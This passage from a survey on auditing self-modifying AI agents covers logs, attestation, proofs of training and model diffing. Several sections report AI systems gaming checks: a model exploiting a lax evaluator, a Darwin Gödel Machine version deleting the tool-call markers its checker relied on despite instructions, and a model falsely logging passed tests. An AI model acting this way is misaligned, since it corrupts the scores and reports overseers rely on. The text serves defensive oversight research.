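One proposal is to control a system's actions separately from its edits to itself. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) states that an agent must not gain permission to do something by creating the ability to do it. An agent could write a skill for downloading packages from a website, but the skill would fail until someone granted access to the site. The paper recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, for a limited time, with separate authorisation or spending limits for actions that rollback cannot undo. Ouroboros applies a similar idea to its choice of model. Switching to another provider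 can change what the agent refuses to do even when its tools and tasks look the same, so the system treats the switch as a configuration change that needs an audit.

Permissions can't prevent an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. A bug-fixing agent must be able to change code, and an edit to its instructions could lead it to write insecure code without any new permission. A system can therefore also compare how versions behave before adopting one. *DoppelVet* (2026) examines updates that a system's usual verifier can't distinguish but that differ in safety, and judges them side by side instead of one at a time. With this method, safety declined in 0.43% of runs over ten generations of self-updates, down from 30.39%.

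### Updating the protected layer

Protecting a layer from edits also protects its mistakes. Ganesan had to rewrite the rules for judging planet claims four times, twice because agents had exploited them. If only people may make such repairs, as in rule 7, the agent cannot weaken its own grader, but errors remain until a person notices and fixes them.

HASE partly automates the repair. In one experiment the model had to pack circles into a square, and its initial evaluator didn't check whether circles overlapped or crossed the edge. The model exploited this and scored 35.46, while the outside evaluator gave the same solution 0. Because the evaluators disagreed, the model could propose a repair, which the software would accept only if it resolved more of the recorded disagreements without breaking cases that already worked. The first repair added the missing checks but allowed overlaps up to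 10⁻⁸, and the model later exploited that tolerance too. A second repair tightened it to the required 10⁻¹². The model then reached a valid score of 2.635983, equal to the best result of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system. Luo and colleagues point out that agreement on past cases does not show that the evaluator is right about future ones.

Another approach is to replace the evaluator at set times. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, divide the search into periods and keep the evaluator fixed within each. At the end of a period, a new evaluator takes over only if it does better on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. The software then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never mixes scores from two standards. If Q is an evaluator's true score on the anchor and every estimate of Q is within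 η of the truth, then choosing the evaluator with the highest estimate guarantees

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

The new evaluator can therefore be worse than the old one by at most twice the measurement error. This guarantee applies to performance on the anchor, so its usefulness depends on how representative the anchor is. On a coding benchmark, the agent from this search passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search with a fixed evaluator.

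Even systems that change their own evaluators keep something fixed. *VeriEvolve* (2026) reviews such systems and finds that each one checks the new evaluator against an outside benchmark, a formal proof checker, known answers or human judgement. For tasks with no correct answers, *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) removes one good quality from a response and tests whether the evaluator prefers the original. A new evaluator must meet set criteria on the same pairs of original and altered responses before it replaces the old one. This check is weaker because the system itself works out which qualities count as good.

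For the bug-fixing agent, the anchor could be a collection of past fixes that human maintainers accepted or rejected. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends using a protected reference like this when rescoring saved candidates under an old and a new evaluator, to check whether the changed decisions are right. Before raising the time limit from 60 to 90 seconds, the company could score its saved fixes under both limits and compare the results with the maintainers' decisions. People would still have to update the collection as the software and the company's standards change.

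## How can an auditor trust the record of changes?

An auditor who relies on a log of changes has to check whether anyone has altered an entry, whether any change is missing, and whether each entry describes what really ran. A log can pass one of these checks and fail the others, and each check needs its own techniques.

| Question | Techniques | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone altered an entry? | Hash chains and Merkle trees | Whether the entries are complete and true |
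| Is any change missing? | A second record kept by an independent party; outside monitoring of a model's output probabilities | Changes that neither of them can see |
| Does the entry describe what ran? | Attestation for prompts, tools and models; proofs of training for weights | Whether the change was a good one |

### Detecting altered entries

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called the file's hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, a one-character edit gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who keeps a file's hash can therefore detect any later edit to the file.

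A hash chain applies this to a whole log. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, contents of entry n).

The bug-fixing agent from the sample policy might produce the log below (with invented four-character hashes).

| n | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skill "reproduce the bug first": accepted | 0000 | 7c1e |
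| 2 | Time limit of 90 seconds: rejected | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Skill "download packages": sent to a person | a94b | 30d2 |

Suppose someone changes "rejected" to "accepted" in entry 2. The entry now hashes to, say, e5f7, which doesn't match the stored a94b. The forger can replace a94b with e5f7, but entry 3 still refers to a94b, so the forger has to recompute every later entry.

Anyone who can write to the whole log can rewrite the entire hash chain. The chain gives protection only if somebody else holds a copy of its latest hash, which a rewritten chain will not match. The operator can publish this hash or put it in storage that the operator cannot overwrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues for keeping such a copy outside the operator's control, because the auditor still has to trust the operator if the log is kept entirely in-house.

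To check one entry in a chain, an auditor has to recompute the hashes that link it to the anchor. A Merkle tree makes this faster by combining the entries' hashes in pairs. With four entries, the software hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d, then computes ab = H(a, b) and cd = H(c, d), and finally the root, H(ab, cd). To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies only d and ab. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the published root.

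This inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, or about log₂ N hashes for N entries. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to yesterday's log and has not changed or removed any. *Right to History* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, the public log of the certificates that identify secure websites, already uses such trees for billions of certificates.

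These methods prove that an entry hasn't been altered, but they don't prove that it was true when it was recorded. If the agent records a hidden-test score of 0.70 when the real score was 0.62, the chain preserves the false score.

### Detecting missing entries

Hashing also can't show that a log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for a tamper-evident agent log, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it protects only the events that reach it.

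Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that this limit applies to every log that an agent and its operator write alone. The proof concerns an agent's actions in general, but applies to edits as follows. Suppose an agent makes edits A and B with approval and logs both. In a second case, it also makes edit C without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule that reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. A rule that certifies that every edit had approval in the first case will therefore wrongly certify the same in the second. Signatures and outside copies of the latest hash don't prevent this, because they cover only the entries that the agent submitted.

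An auditor can check the agent's record against a second one that neither the agent nor its operating team writes. In Zhao's teaching example, a firm's agent supplies a correctly signed log of three external emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. For edits, the second record could come from the service that installs new versions, if no edit can take effect without passing through it. One authenticated edit missing from a complete list of approvals refutes the claim that every edit was approved, but confirming the claim requires a record that would reveal any unapproved edit. Under Zhao's rule, if a necessary record is lost, the auditor must give the verdict "undecidable" and name what is missing.

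Such second records are rare. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. It also found gaps that nobody had created deliberately. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness refused the reply and recorded neither it nor the refusal. This or a similar refusal left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs, although every record looked orderly.

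Dai and colleagues built a second record, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. It logs all traffic between the harness and the model, every process started and every file changed. Software then compares the two records, treating items found only in the ledger as omissions and items found only in the harness's record as inventions or rewrites. With the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 planted alterations, including 29 of 30 omissions. It also flagged 15 of 84 unaltered records, and all 15 came from SWE-agent and had real gaps. In a separate test of AI readers given only the harness's record, the best reader noticed about half of the alterations.

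An auditor who relies on the ledger must trust whoever runs it. To check their ledger, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched exactly. The experiments covered ordinary coding tasks of up to seven minutes, not self-modification. In a self-modifying system, a log of every changed file would include a new skill that the agent had failed to report, but it would miss changes stored elsewhere, such as memory on a remote service or weights that an outside provider retrains.

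### Checking which version is running

Even a complete log may describe a version other than the one in use. Attestation addresses this by measuring the running system and comparing the result with the approved version. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), before an agent handles a request, a monitor checks that the model is the approved one, that each listed tool still points to the approved code, and that the hash of the system prompt matches the approved one. If any check fails, it refuses the request. This was a simulation, and the monitor ran the checks only when a request arrived, so it would miss an agent that rewrote its prompt halfway through a task. It also did not measure the underlying machine, as a full system would.

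The scheme in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* voids an agent's credentials after any change, including a change to its memory. The review compares this to measured boot, in which a computer hashes each piece of software as it starts. The comparison fails for text that changes all the time, because any edit changes the hash, whether it corrects a comma or adds an instruction to skip permission checks. An agent that writes a memory after every task would therefore lose its credentials after every task. The review concludes that natural-language content "must be hashed meaningfully" but leaves open how to do so. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) describes the same difficulty for learning. If the hash covers an agent's weights, prompt or summaries, any learning that changes them invalidates the agent's certified identity, even when its behaviour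 improves.

*Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing only the agent's mandate, its prohibitions and the upper limit on its authority. Weights, memory and skills can change freely, while a fixed monitor checks the effect of each action against the limit. Only the operator can raise the limit, by signing the change. Qin and colleagues prove that the chance of the agent ever exceeding its authority depends on errors in the monitor, its implementation and the cryptography, however badly the agent has learned. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to build a reliable monitor for arbitrary commands and scripts. An auditor can also learn from an unchanged hash only that the agent's permissions are the same, not whether the agent itself has changed.

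A workable compromise is to sort the agent's parts by how often they change and how much harm a change could do. A new model, tool or permission would void the agent's credentials, while a new memory would only add an entry to the log. This fits rule 5 of the sample policy, but a harmful instruction stored in memory would not trigger a new authorisation.

### Proving how weights came about

A hash can identify a set of weights but not how they were produced. Suppose a developer records that version 13 is version 12 after 500 training steps on a certain dataset. An auditor could check this by repeating the training, but would need the data, the weights and similar computing power. A zero-knowledge proof of training lets the developer prove the claim without revealing the data or weights. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies this method to a type of model built from decision trees. It defines the proof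 as showing that the developer knows a dataset D for which M = Train(D), where M is the model and Train is the declared training procedure.

The developer first publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints that fix the data and weights without revealing them. Software then expresses the training as a large set of equations in whole-number arithmetic. The developer must show that the secret values satisfy all the equations by answering random challenges that a false claim would almost certainly fail. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds a policy on permitted data. The proof fails if the developer uses a forbidden example, skips an update or changes a training setting.

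Such proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the proof must account for every intermediate value, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips are not built for. The table combines figures they collected with others from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The hardware and settings differ, so the times are only roughly comparable.

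| System | What it proves | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10.1 million | 882 s |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One LoRA step | Not reported | 16.8–31.2 s |
| zkLLMPoT | The score of finished weights on an auditor's test | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s |
| zkLLMPoT | The same | 13 billion | 131 s |

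LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights fixed. VeriLoRA takes 249 seconds to prove each LoRA training step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days, compared with about four minutes for the training. That may be acceptable for an occasional update but not for a system that retrains every hour. Proving full training is much harder. Kaizen's 10.1-million-parameter model is an image classifier, and Liang and colleagues consider proving every training step of a large language model impractical with current techniques.

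Liang and colleagues' system avoids the problem by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer can't tune the weights to the test. The developer then proves what score the weights achieve. The work required does not grow with the length of training, and checking takes less than half a second. However, Liang and colleagues added up the times from measurements of separate operations and did not time a complete proof. The method can't confirm a log entry about how the weights were produced, though it could support a claim that a measured property still holds.

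Methods that take less computation require more trust or give weaker guarantees. Xia and colleagues list secure hardware, which requires trust in the chip's maker; repeated execution by several providers, at least one of which must be honest; and replaying parts of the training from saved checkpoints, which gives only statistical evidence. Even a perfect proof of training doesn't show that the training was a good idea, since a developer can prove that a harmful dataset produced a harmful model.

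### Detecting undisclosed changes from outside

All these methods need the developer's cooperation. An outsider who can only send requests to a model can still notice some undisclosed changes. Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and repeat this several times. Later they do the same again and compute

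S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|.

S is rarely zero even for an unchanged model, because server load and differences between machines shift the numbers slightly. So the researchers pool the two sets of replies, split them at random many times and recompute S for each split. If few random splits give an S as large as the original split did, the model has probably changed.

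The TinyChange benchmark, built to measure the method's sensitivity, contains 58 altered variants of each of five open models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters). The alterations were fine-tuning, LoRA, deleting weights and adding random noise, each at several strengths. The method scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. A test based on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, which is within the margin of error of the method's score, and a comparison of longer replies scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with the method, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with the longer replies.

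The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, or the deletion of about one weight in a thousand. A LoRA step was harder to detect, because it moved the smallest model's weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. This is a serious gap for systems that update themselves with LoRA.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. A dishonest provider could recognise the test request and return stored answers.

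An alarm does not show what changed or whether the change matters. New weights, new server hardware or a single harmless training step can each set one off. In one suspected case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because the provider had made a superficial change to how it converted text to tokens. The test can also miss changes. For example, a provider could make a model's answers shorter without affecting the first token. The method is most useful as a cheap way to tell when to look further. If an alarm coincides with an entry in the change log, the auditor can review that entry. If not, the auditor can ask the provider what happened.

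## What does reviewing code and prompt changes reveal?

Once an auditor has a trustworthy record of changes, a person or another language model can read the changes to prompts and code line by line. Reading them can expose cheating, such as an edit that inflates a score. It is less useful for predicting how the agent will behave after a legitimate edit.

### What counts as tampering

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, tested how well language models find cheating edits. They define harness tampering as a change that raises measured performance without a matching gain in ability, or that breaks an integrity rule, such as a limit on which data the agent may use. In their opening example, most of the change is harmless, but two lines replace the agent's real accuracy with 1.0 just before the software saves it. The definition does not depend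 on what the model intended or whether the edit helped the new version win, so an honest mistake can count as tampering.

Each case gets two labels. The functional role is the part of the self-improvement loop where the failure occurs:

- **Execution** sets up and runs a version of the agent.
- **Evaluation** turns the results into scores or judgements.
- **Selection** decides which versions to keep.
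- **Recording** stores versions, results and decisions.
- **Propagation** passes versions, records or memory to later rounds.

The obligation is the condition that the edit violates. The table lists all seven, with invented examples except for the saved accuracy of 1.0.

| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Counting a bug as fixed if the program merely starts |
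| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it represents | Saving an accuracy of 1.0 whatever the result |
| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows its set procedure | Choosing the best version without the required validation run |
| Authorisation and access boundaries | Actions and data stay within what is permitted | Reading the hidden tests |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | A protected object stays intact | Rewriting a test that guards the grader |
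| Provenance and source attribution | Each item is linked to the right version, run and source | Giving a new version its predecessor's score |
| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present | Dropping failed tasks before averaging |

### Testing auditors on planted edits

Real changes have no verified labels marking them as tampered or harmless, so Wang and colleagues planted edits whose labels they knew. They started from recorded changes in Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, which searches for better sequences of model calls. For each change, the model GPT 5.6 Sol wrote one to five pairs of edits. Each pair had a tampered edit and a harmless one in the same place, with the same apparent purpose. For instance, both might clean up the results before averaging, but the harmless edit removes duplicates while the tampered one removes failures. Because Sol wrote both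 edits, an auditor could not pick out the tampered one by recognising Sol's style.

The auditors had two tasks. In classification (1,765 samples), an auditor received the whole change, the original code and the line numbers of one passage, and had to decide whether that passage was tampering. In localisation (1,801 samples), it received no line numbers and had to find the tampered lines. The table gives results for five of the ten auditors. All columns after the first concern localisation.

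| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Tampered edits found | Harmless edits flagged | Obligation correctly named | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | 55.2% | $168.90 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | 61.3% | $244.00 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | 46.0% | $7.90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | 16.4% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | 59.2% | $3.50 |

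Opus 5 was the most accurate at classifying marked passages, where guessing scored 49.6%, and Sol found the most tampered edits. Localisation, in which the model must find the suspicious lines itself, is harder than classification and closer to an auditor's real job. Luna almost matched Opus 5 on marked passages but missed a quarter of the tampered edits when it had to search for them. The trained Qwen model found many tampered edits only because it flagged nearly everything.

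Auditors were worse at explaining tampered edits than at detecting them. In localisation, Sol named the right obligation for 61.3% of tampered edits and the right role for 49.2%. These figures count missed edits as wrong answers. Among the edits it found, Sol named the right obligation for roughly seven in ten. Human reviewers can therefore rely on a flag more for finding a suspect edit than for identifying what is wrong with it.

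Sol may have had an advantage because it was searching for edits it had written. The advantage is probably small, since Opus 5, from a different company, found almost as many. A more serious concern is that planted edits may not resemble natural ones. Wang and colleagues showed Sol examples of real tampering they had identified by hand, but then told it which obligation to violate. An agent trying to raise its score may make subtler edits or spread them over several files.

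Other studies suggest that detection depends on how obvious the cheating is. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems that made it easy to cheat by editing the test files or writing the expected answers into their programs. Language models acting as judges were highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating, and hidden tests added little. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) covers a wider range, with 517 records of agents' work and 54 categories of exploit. The best model, GPT-5.2, detected 45% of the cheating when it judged each record alone and 63% when it could compare several. Models had more difficulty detecting cheating that depends on the code's meaning than cheating visible in its form. An auditor may therefore do better by comparing a change with others from the same system than by judging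 each change in isolation.

### How many flags are correct?

A false-alarm rate of 6.3% sounds low, but most edits may be harmless, and each of them can trigger a false alarm. If a fraction p of edits is tampered, then

share of flags that are correct = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)),

where recall is the share of tampered edits that the auditor finds. The next table applies Luna's recall of 74.9% and false-alarm rate of 6.3% to 10,000 edits.

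| Tampered edits | Found | Missed | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 75 | 25 | 624 | 11% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 749 | 251 | 567 | 57% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,498 | 502 | 504 | 75% |

If 1% of edits are tampered with, a reviewer has to read about nine flagged edits to find one that was. The auditor is still useful, because the reviewer reads about 700 edits instead of 10,000 and catches three-quarters of the tampering. But a system that automatically rejected every flagged edit would mostly reject good ones.

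The share of tampered edits among those Luna did not flag would also rise with the base rate, from about 0.3% in the first row to 6.3% in the last.

Switching to an auditor with higher recall does not necessarily help. At a base rate of 1%, only 9% of Sol's flags would be correct, because Sol also raises more false alarms. More than half of Gemini 3.7 Flash's flags would be correct, but it would miss three-quarters of the tampering. An operator who can check many flags would prefer Sol, while one who wants to block edits automatically would need a false-alarm rate closer to Gemini's.

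These calculations assume that recall and false-alarm rates stay the same as tampering becomes rarer. The rates may change, because *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* found that the ratio of honest to cheating records substantially affected detection. The false-alarm rate used here may also overstate the rate for ordinary edits, because Wang and colleagues measured it on harmless edits that Sol had written as counterparts to tampered ones.

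### Findings in real runs

Wang and colleagues then used Luna, chosen for its low cost, to audit published runs of five systems. One was ADAS, an earlier system in which a model writes new agents as code. They included ScientistOne, a research system, as a borderline case because it edits its workspace but does not evolve its own harness.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent | Most common role |
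|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown | Execution (42%) |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | Evaluation (59%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | Execution (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | Evaluation (38%) |

The fourth column comes from tracing each final agent back through its ancestors and averaging over runs. In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations remained in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. An auditor who reads only the latest change would miss them, so an audit of the version in use has to cover its whole lineage. The published ADAS files don't contain enough information to reconstruct the lineage.

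These figures are weaker evidence than the results on planted edits. One model made all the judgements, and the real changes have no verified labels, although Wang and colleagues inspected a sample by hand. The percentages are also shares of iterations, and an iteration can contain many edits. If each harmless edit independently had a 6.3% chance of a false alarm, an iteration of three harmless edits would produce at least one false alarm 18% of the time (1 − 0.937³), and an iteration of ten would do so 48% of the time. Some of the gap between AFlow and Hyperagents could therefore come from a difference in the number of edits per iteration.

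Most of the findings could still be correct, because ordinary edits may trigger fewer false alarms than the planted ones. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering and probably missed some real tampering. The audit suggests that tampering, in this broad sense, occurs in several systems, but it can't establish how often.

Zhang and colleagues kept the official scoring fixed in the main *Hyperagents* experiments, so "evaluation" in those findings probably refers to code that the agent wrote to judge or track its own performance.

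### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers confirmed one case of tampering themselves. It began with a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the model's input grew very long, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, adds that the false log then misled the agent into concluding that its code had passed. Reading the agent's code would not have revealed this, because no edit had caused it, but an independent record of tool calls, like the ledger that Dai and colleagues built, would have.

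The researchers then asked the system to fix the problem. The harness wrote special markers into the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the checking software flagged them as an imitated tool call. A version could score up to 2 points, one for avoiding such imitations and another for actually using tools.

During 150 iterations, one version reached 1.67 legitimately, partly by improving the logs and removing invented results. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers that the checking software relied on, although its instructions forbade changing them. The model could still invent tool results, but the software could no longer detect them.

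In the diff, this edit looks like tidying up. It replaces three marked entries with one structured record of the tool's name, input and result, and a comment mentions the new format. To see the problem, a reviewer would have to know that the instructions protected the markers and that the checking software depended on them. Sakana AI says the archive helped its team catch the edit quickly because it keeps a traceable lineage of every change.

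The case also suggests why auditors struggle to classify the violation. The edit changed how the harness recorded tool calls, which suggests a recording violation. But it also broke an explicit instruction (procedural integrity) and made the score meaningless (measurement validity), so two competent reviewers could choose different labels.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding the code did not prevent the cheating here because the agent could edit the file containing the markers the code relied on, so a grader's inputs need protection as well as its code.

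Reviewers can spot some warning signs without understanding an edit. Shah and Kathrotia list commands that read a project's version history (where the correct fix may be stored), a sharp gap between visible and hidden test results, unexpected changes to configuration or memory files, and sudden jumps in the amount of text the agent uses. These can help reviewers decide which harmless-looking edits to examine more closely.

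### Predicting behaviour from an edit

A well-informed reader of the code could work out the direct effect of removing the markers. The effect of a prompt edit is much harder to predict because it depends on how a model responds. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example from April 2026, in which engineers, not an agent, changed the harness of the company's coding tool. They added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no decline. After the release, performance fell by 3% on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after introducing it. A reviewer could easily have understood the instruction but would have had little reason to expect from its wording that it would make the agent worse at coding.

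Reviewers can misjudge code as well. Another change was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. When the company later had two of its models review the change, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is only one bug, but it shows that a recorded approval means little unless the record also states who reviewed the change and how much of the surrounding code they could see.

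Whoever writes an edit may not foresee what it will break. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the agent that edited the harness had to predict which of 89 tasks each round of edits would fix and which it might break. Over nine rounds, 33.7% of the fixes it predicted occurred, and it predicted 51.4% of all the fixes that occurred. Both figures are about five times what random guessing would achieve. The agent predicted breakages less well, although it had written the edits and studied detailed reports of earlier runs. Only 11.8% of the breakages it predicted occurred, and it predicted only 11.1% of all the breakages that occurred, both about twice what guessing would achieve. Some breakages were probably due to chance, since each task ran only twice per round, and no reviewer could have predicted those. An independent reviewer might do better than the agent, but the experiment did not test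 one.

An auditor can also compare what the agent does with and without an edit. In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 programming tasks, once with a written skill and once without. Their software divided each run into phases, such as writing code and testing it, then matched the phases of the two runs and recorded where the agent's actions differed.

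The skills raised the average pass rate by only 0.3 percentage points, partly because the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests on 37 of the tasks. But the software found 696 differences in behaviour and 522 instances of five recurring patterns, which an auditor who looked only at pass rates would have missed. Sometimes the agent added useful checks for unusual cases. At other times, it copied text from the skill that did not suit the project, or created files that nobody had asked for. With the skills, it also used almost twice as much text on average.

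The exact counts are uncertain because Zhou and colleagues ran each condition only once, and two runs of an unchanged agent also differ. Their method can also miss failures. On the only task where the pass rate fell, the agent stopped too early, which none of the harmful patterns covered.

When the bug-fixing agent adds a skill telling itself to reproduce each bug with a failing test before writing a fix, an auditor can read the edit and confirm that it changes one permitted file, adds no tool or permission, and contains no instruction to alter a score, edit a log or open the hidden tests. The auditor can't tell from the text whether the agent will follow the instruction, since written rules can fail, as one did in Shah and Kathrotia's experiment. The auditor also can't tell whether the agent will now spend so long reproducing bugs that it fixes fewer of them, or start leaving test files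 in the company's code. To find out, someone has to run the old and new versions on the same tasks.

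## What does comparing two versions of a model reveal?

When a self-modifying system retrains its own model, a reviewer can't read the change as text. Suppose the company with the bug-fixing agent lets it fine-tune its model every night on fixes that the maintainers accepted. In the morning, an auditor has two files of several billion numbers each, and most of the numbers may differ. The auditor wants to know whether the model's behaviour changed, how it changed, and whether anything else changed with it. Model diffing, which compares the two versions, can often detect a change and sometimes identify it, but no current method can show that nothing else changed.

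### Why changed weights do not read like changed code

Unlike a line of code, a single weight has no meaning that a programmer can look up. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review evidence that networks represent more features (properties such as "is written in French") than they have dimensions to store them in. The features therefore overlap, each spread over many numbers, so changing one weight can slightly affect many features.

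Different weights can also produce the same behaviour. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that reordering a layer's hidden units, together with the weights that connect them, changes much of the file but leaves the model's outputs the same. Even training with the same aim can move the weights in unrelated directions. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models to comply with harmful requests, once with LoRA and once by updating all the weights. They then compared the directions that distinguished harmful from harmless training under the two methods. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was between 0.003 and 0.006 for three models and 0.951 for the fourth.

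The size of the weight change is also a poor guide to its effect on behavior. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports on successive versions of one fine-tuned model. A version whose weights had moved by 2.2 parts in 100,000 solved 46 of 67 terminal tasks, and one whose weights had moved by 3.1 parts solved 52.5 on average. Some of that gap may be chance, since the first version was run only once. In Bao and colleagues' tests, size alone scored 0.709 at separating harmful from harmless fine-tuning, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

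### Comparing what the models write

The simplest approach is to give both versions the same prompts and look for patterns in how their answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two ways of doing this on 1,000 prompts from real users. In one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and a language model sums up each group in a sentence. In the other, a separate model reads all the answers, and software finds which of that model's internal features are active more often for one version's answers. A judge model then checks the claimed differences on 500 new prompts.

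Both methods found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Direct counts confirmed that the newer preview used tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. Both methods also detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice had begun to give harmful advice. Whenever harmful advice appeared in a pair of answers, this finding correctly identified which model gave it. But it appeared in only 3.4% of pairs, so an average over all answers could easily hide it.

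Neither method found the main change in a third model, which earlier researchers had fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. The methods correctly reported that the model's answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken off or repetitive, but these were side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues looked into the failure and found that the model had never stated its assumption on these prompts. Few of the prompts gave it an occasion to, and even on those the behaviour was rare and inconsistent. An auditor who received this report would have had a list of real differences and no hint that the main one was missing. The evaluation would not reveal the omission either, because it measures the quality of the reported claims and can't count the differences that nobody reported.

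### Comparing next-token probabilities

A model's next-token probabilities can show a tendency towards a word that the model never writes. Chauvin and colleagues used these probabilities to detect undisclosed changes to models. The Diff Mining method (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into these probabilities, to work out what the training behind a change was about.

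For a token v and a piece of text x, the method computes

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the new model − logit of v in the old model.

At each position in a collection of ordinary texts, the method lists the K tokens with the largest Δ. It then ranks every token by how often it appears in these lists.

Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, K is 2, and someone has fine-tuned the new model on texts about baking. The auditor does not know this and runs both models on one position in each of three unrelated texts. The table shows invented values of Δ, with the two largest at each position in bold.

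| Token | Weather report | Football report | Tax advice | Times in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | +0.1 | **+0.7** | −0.2 | 1 |
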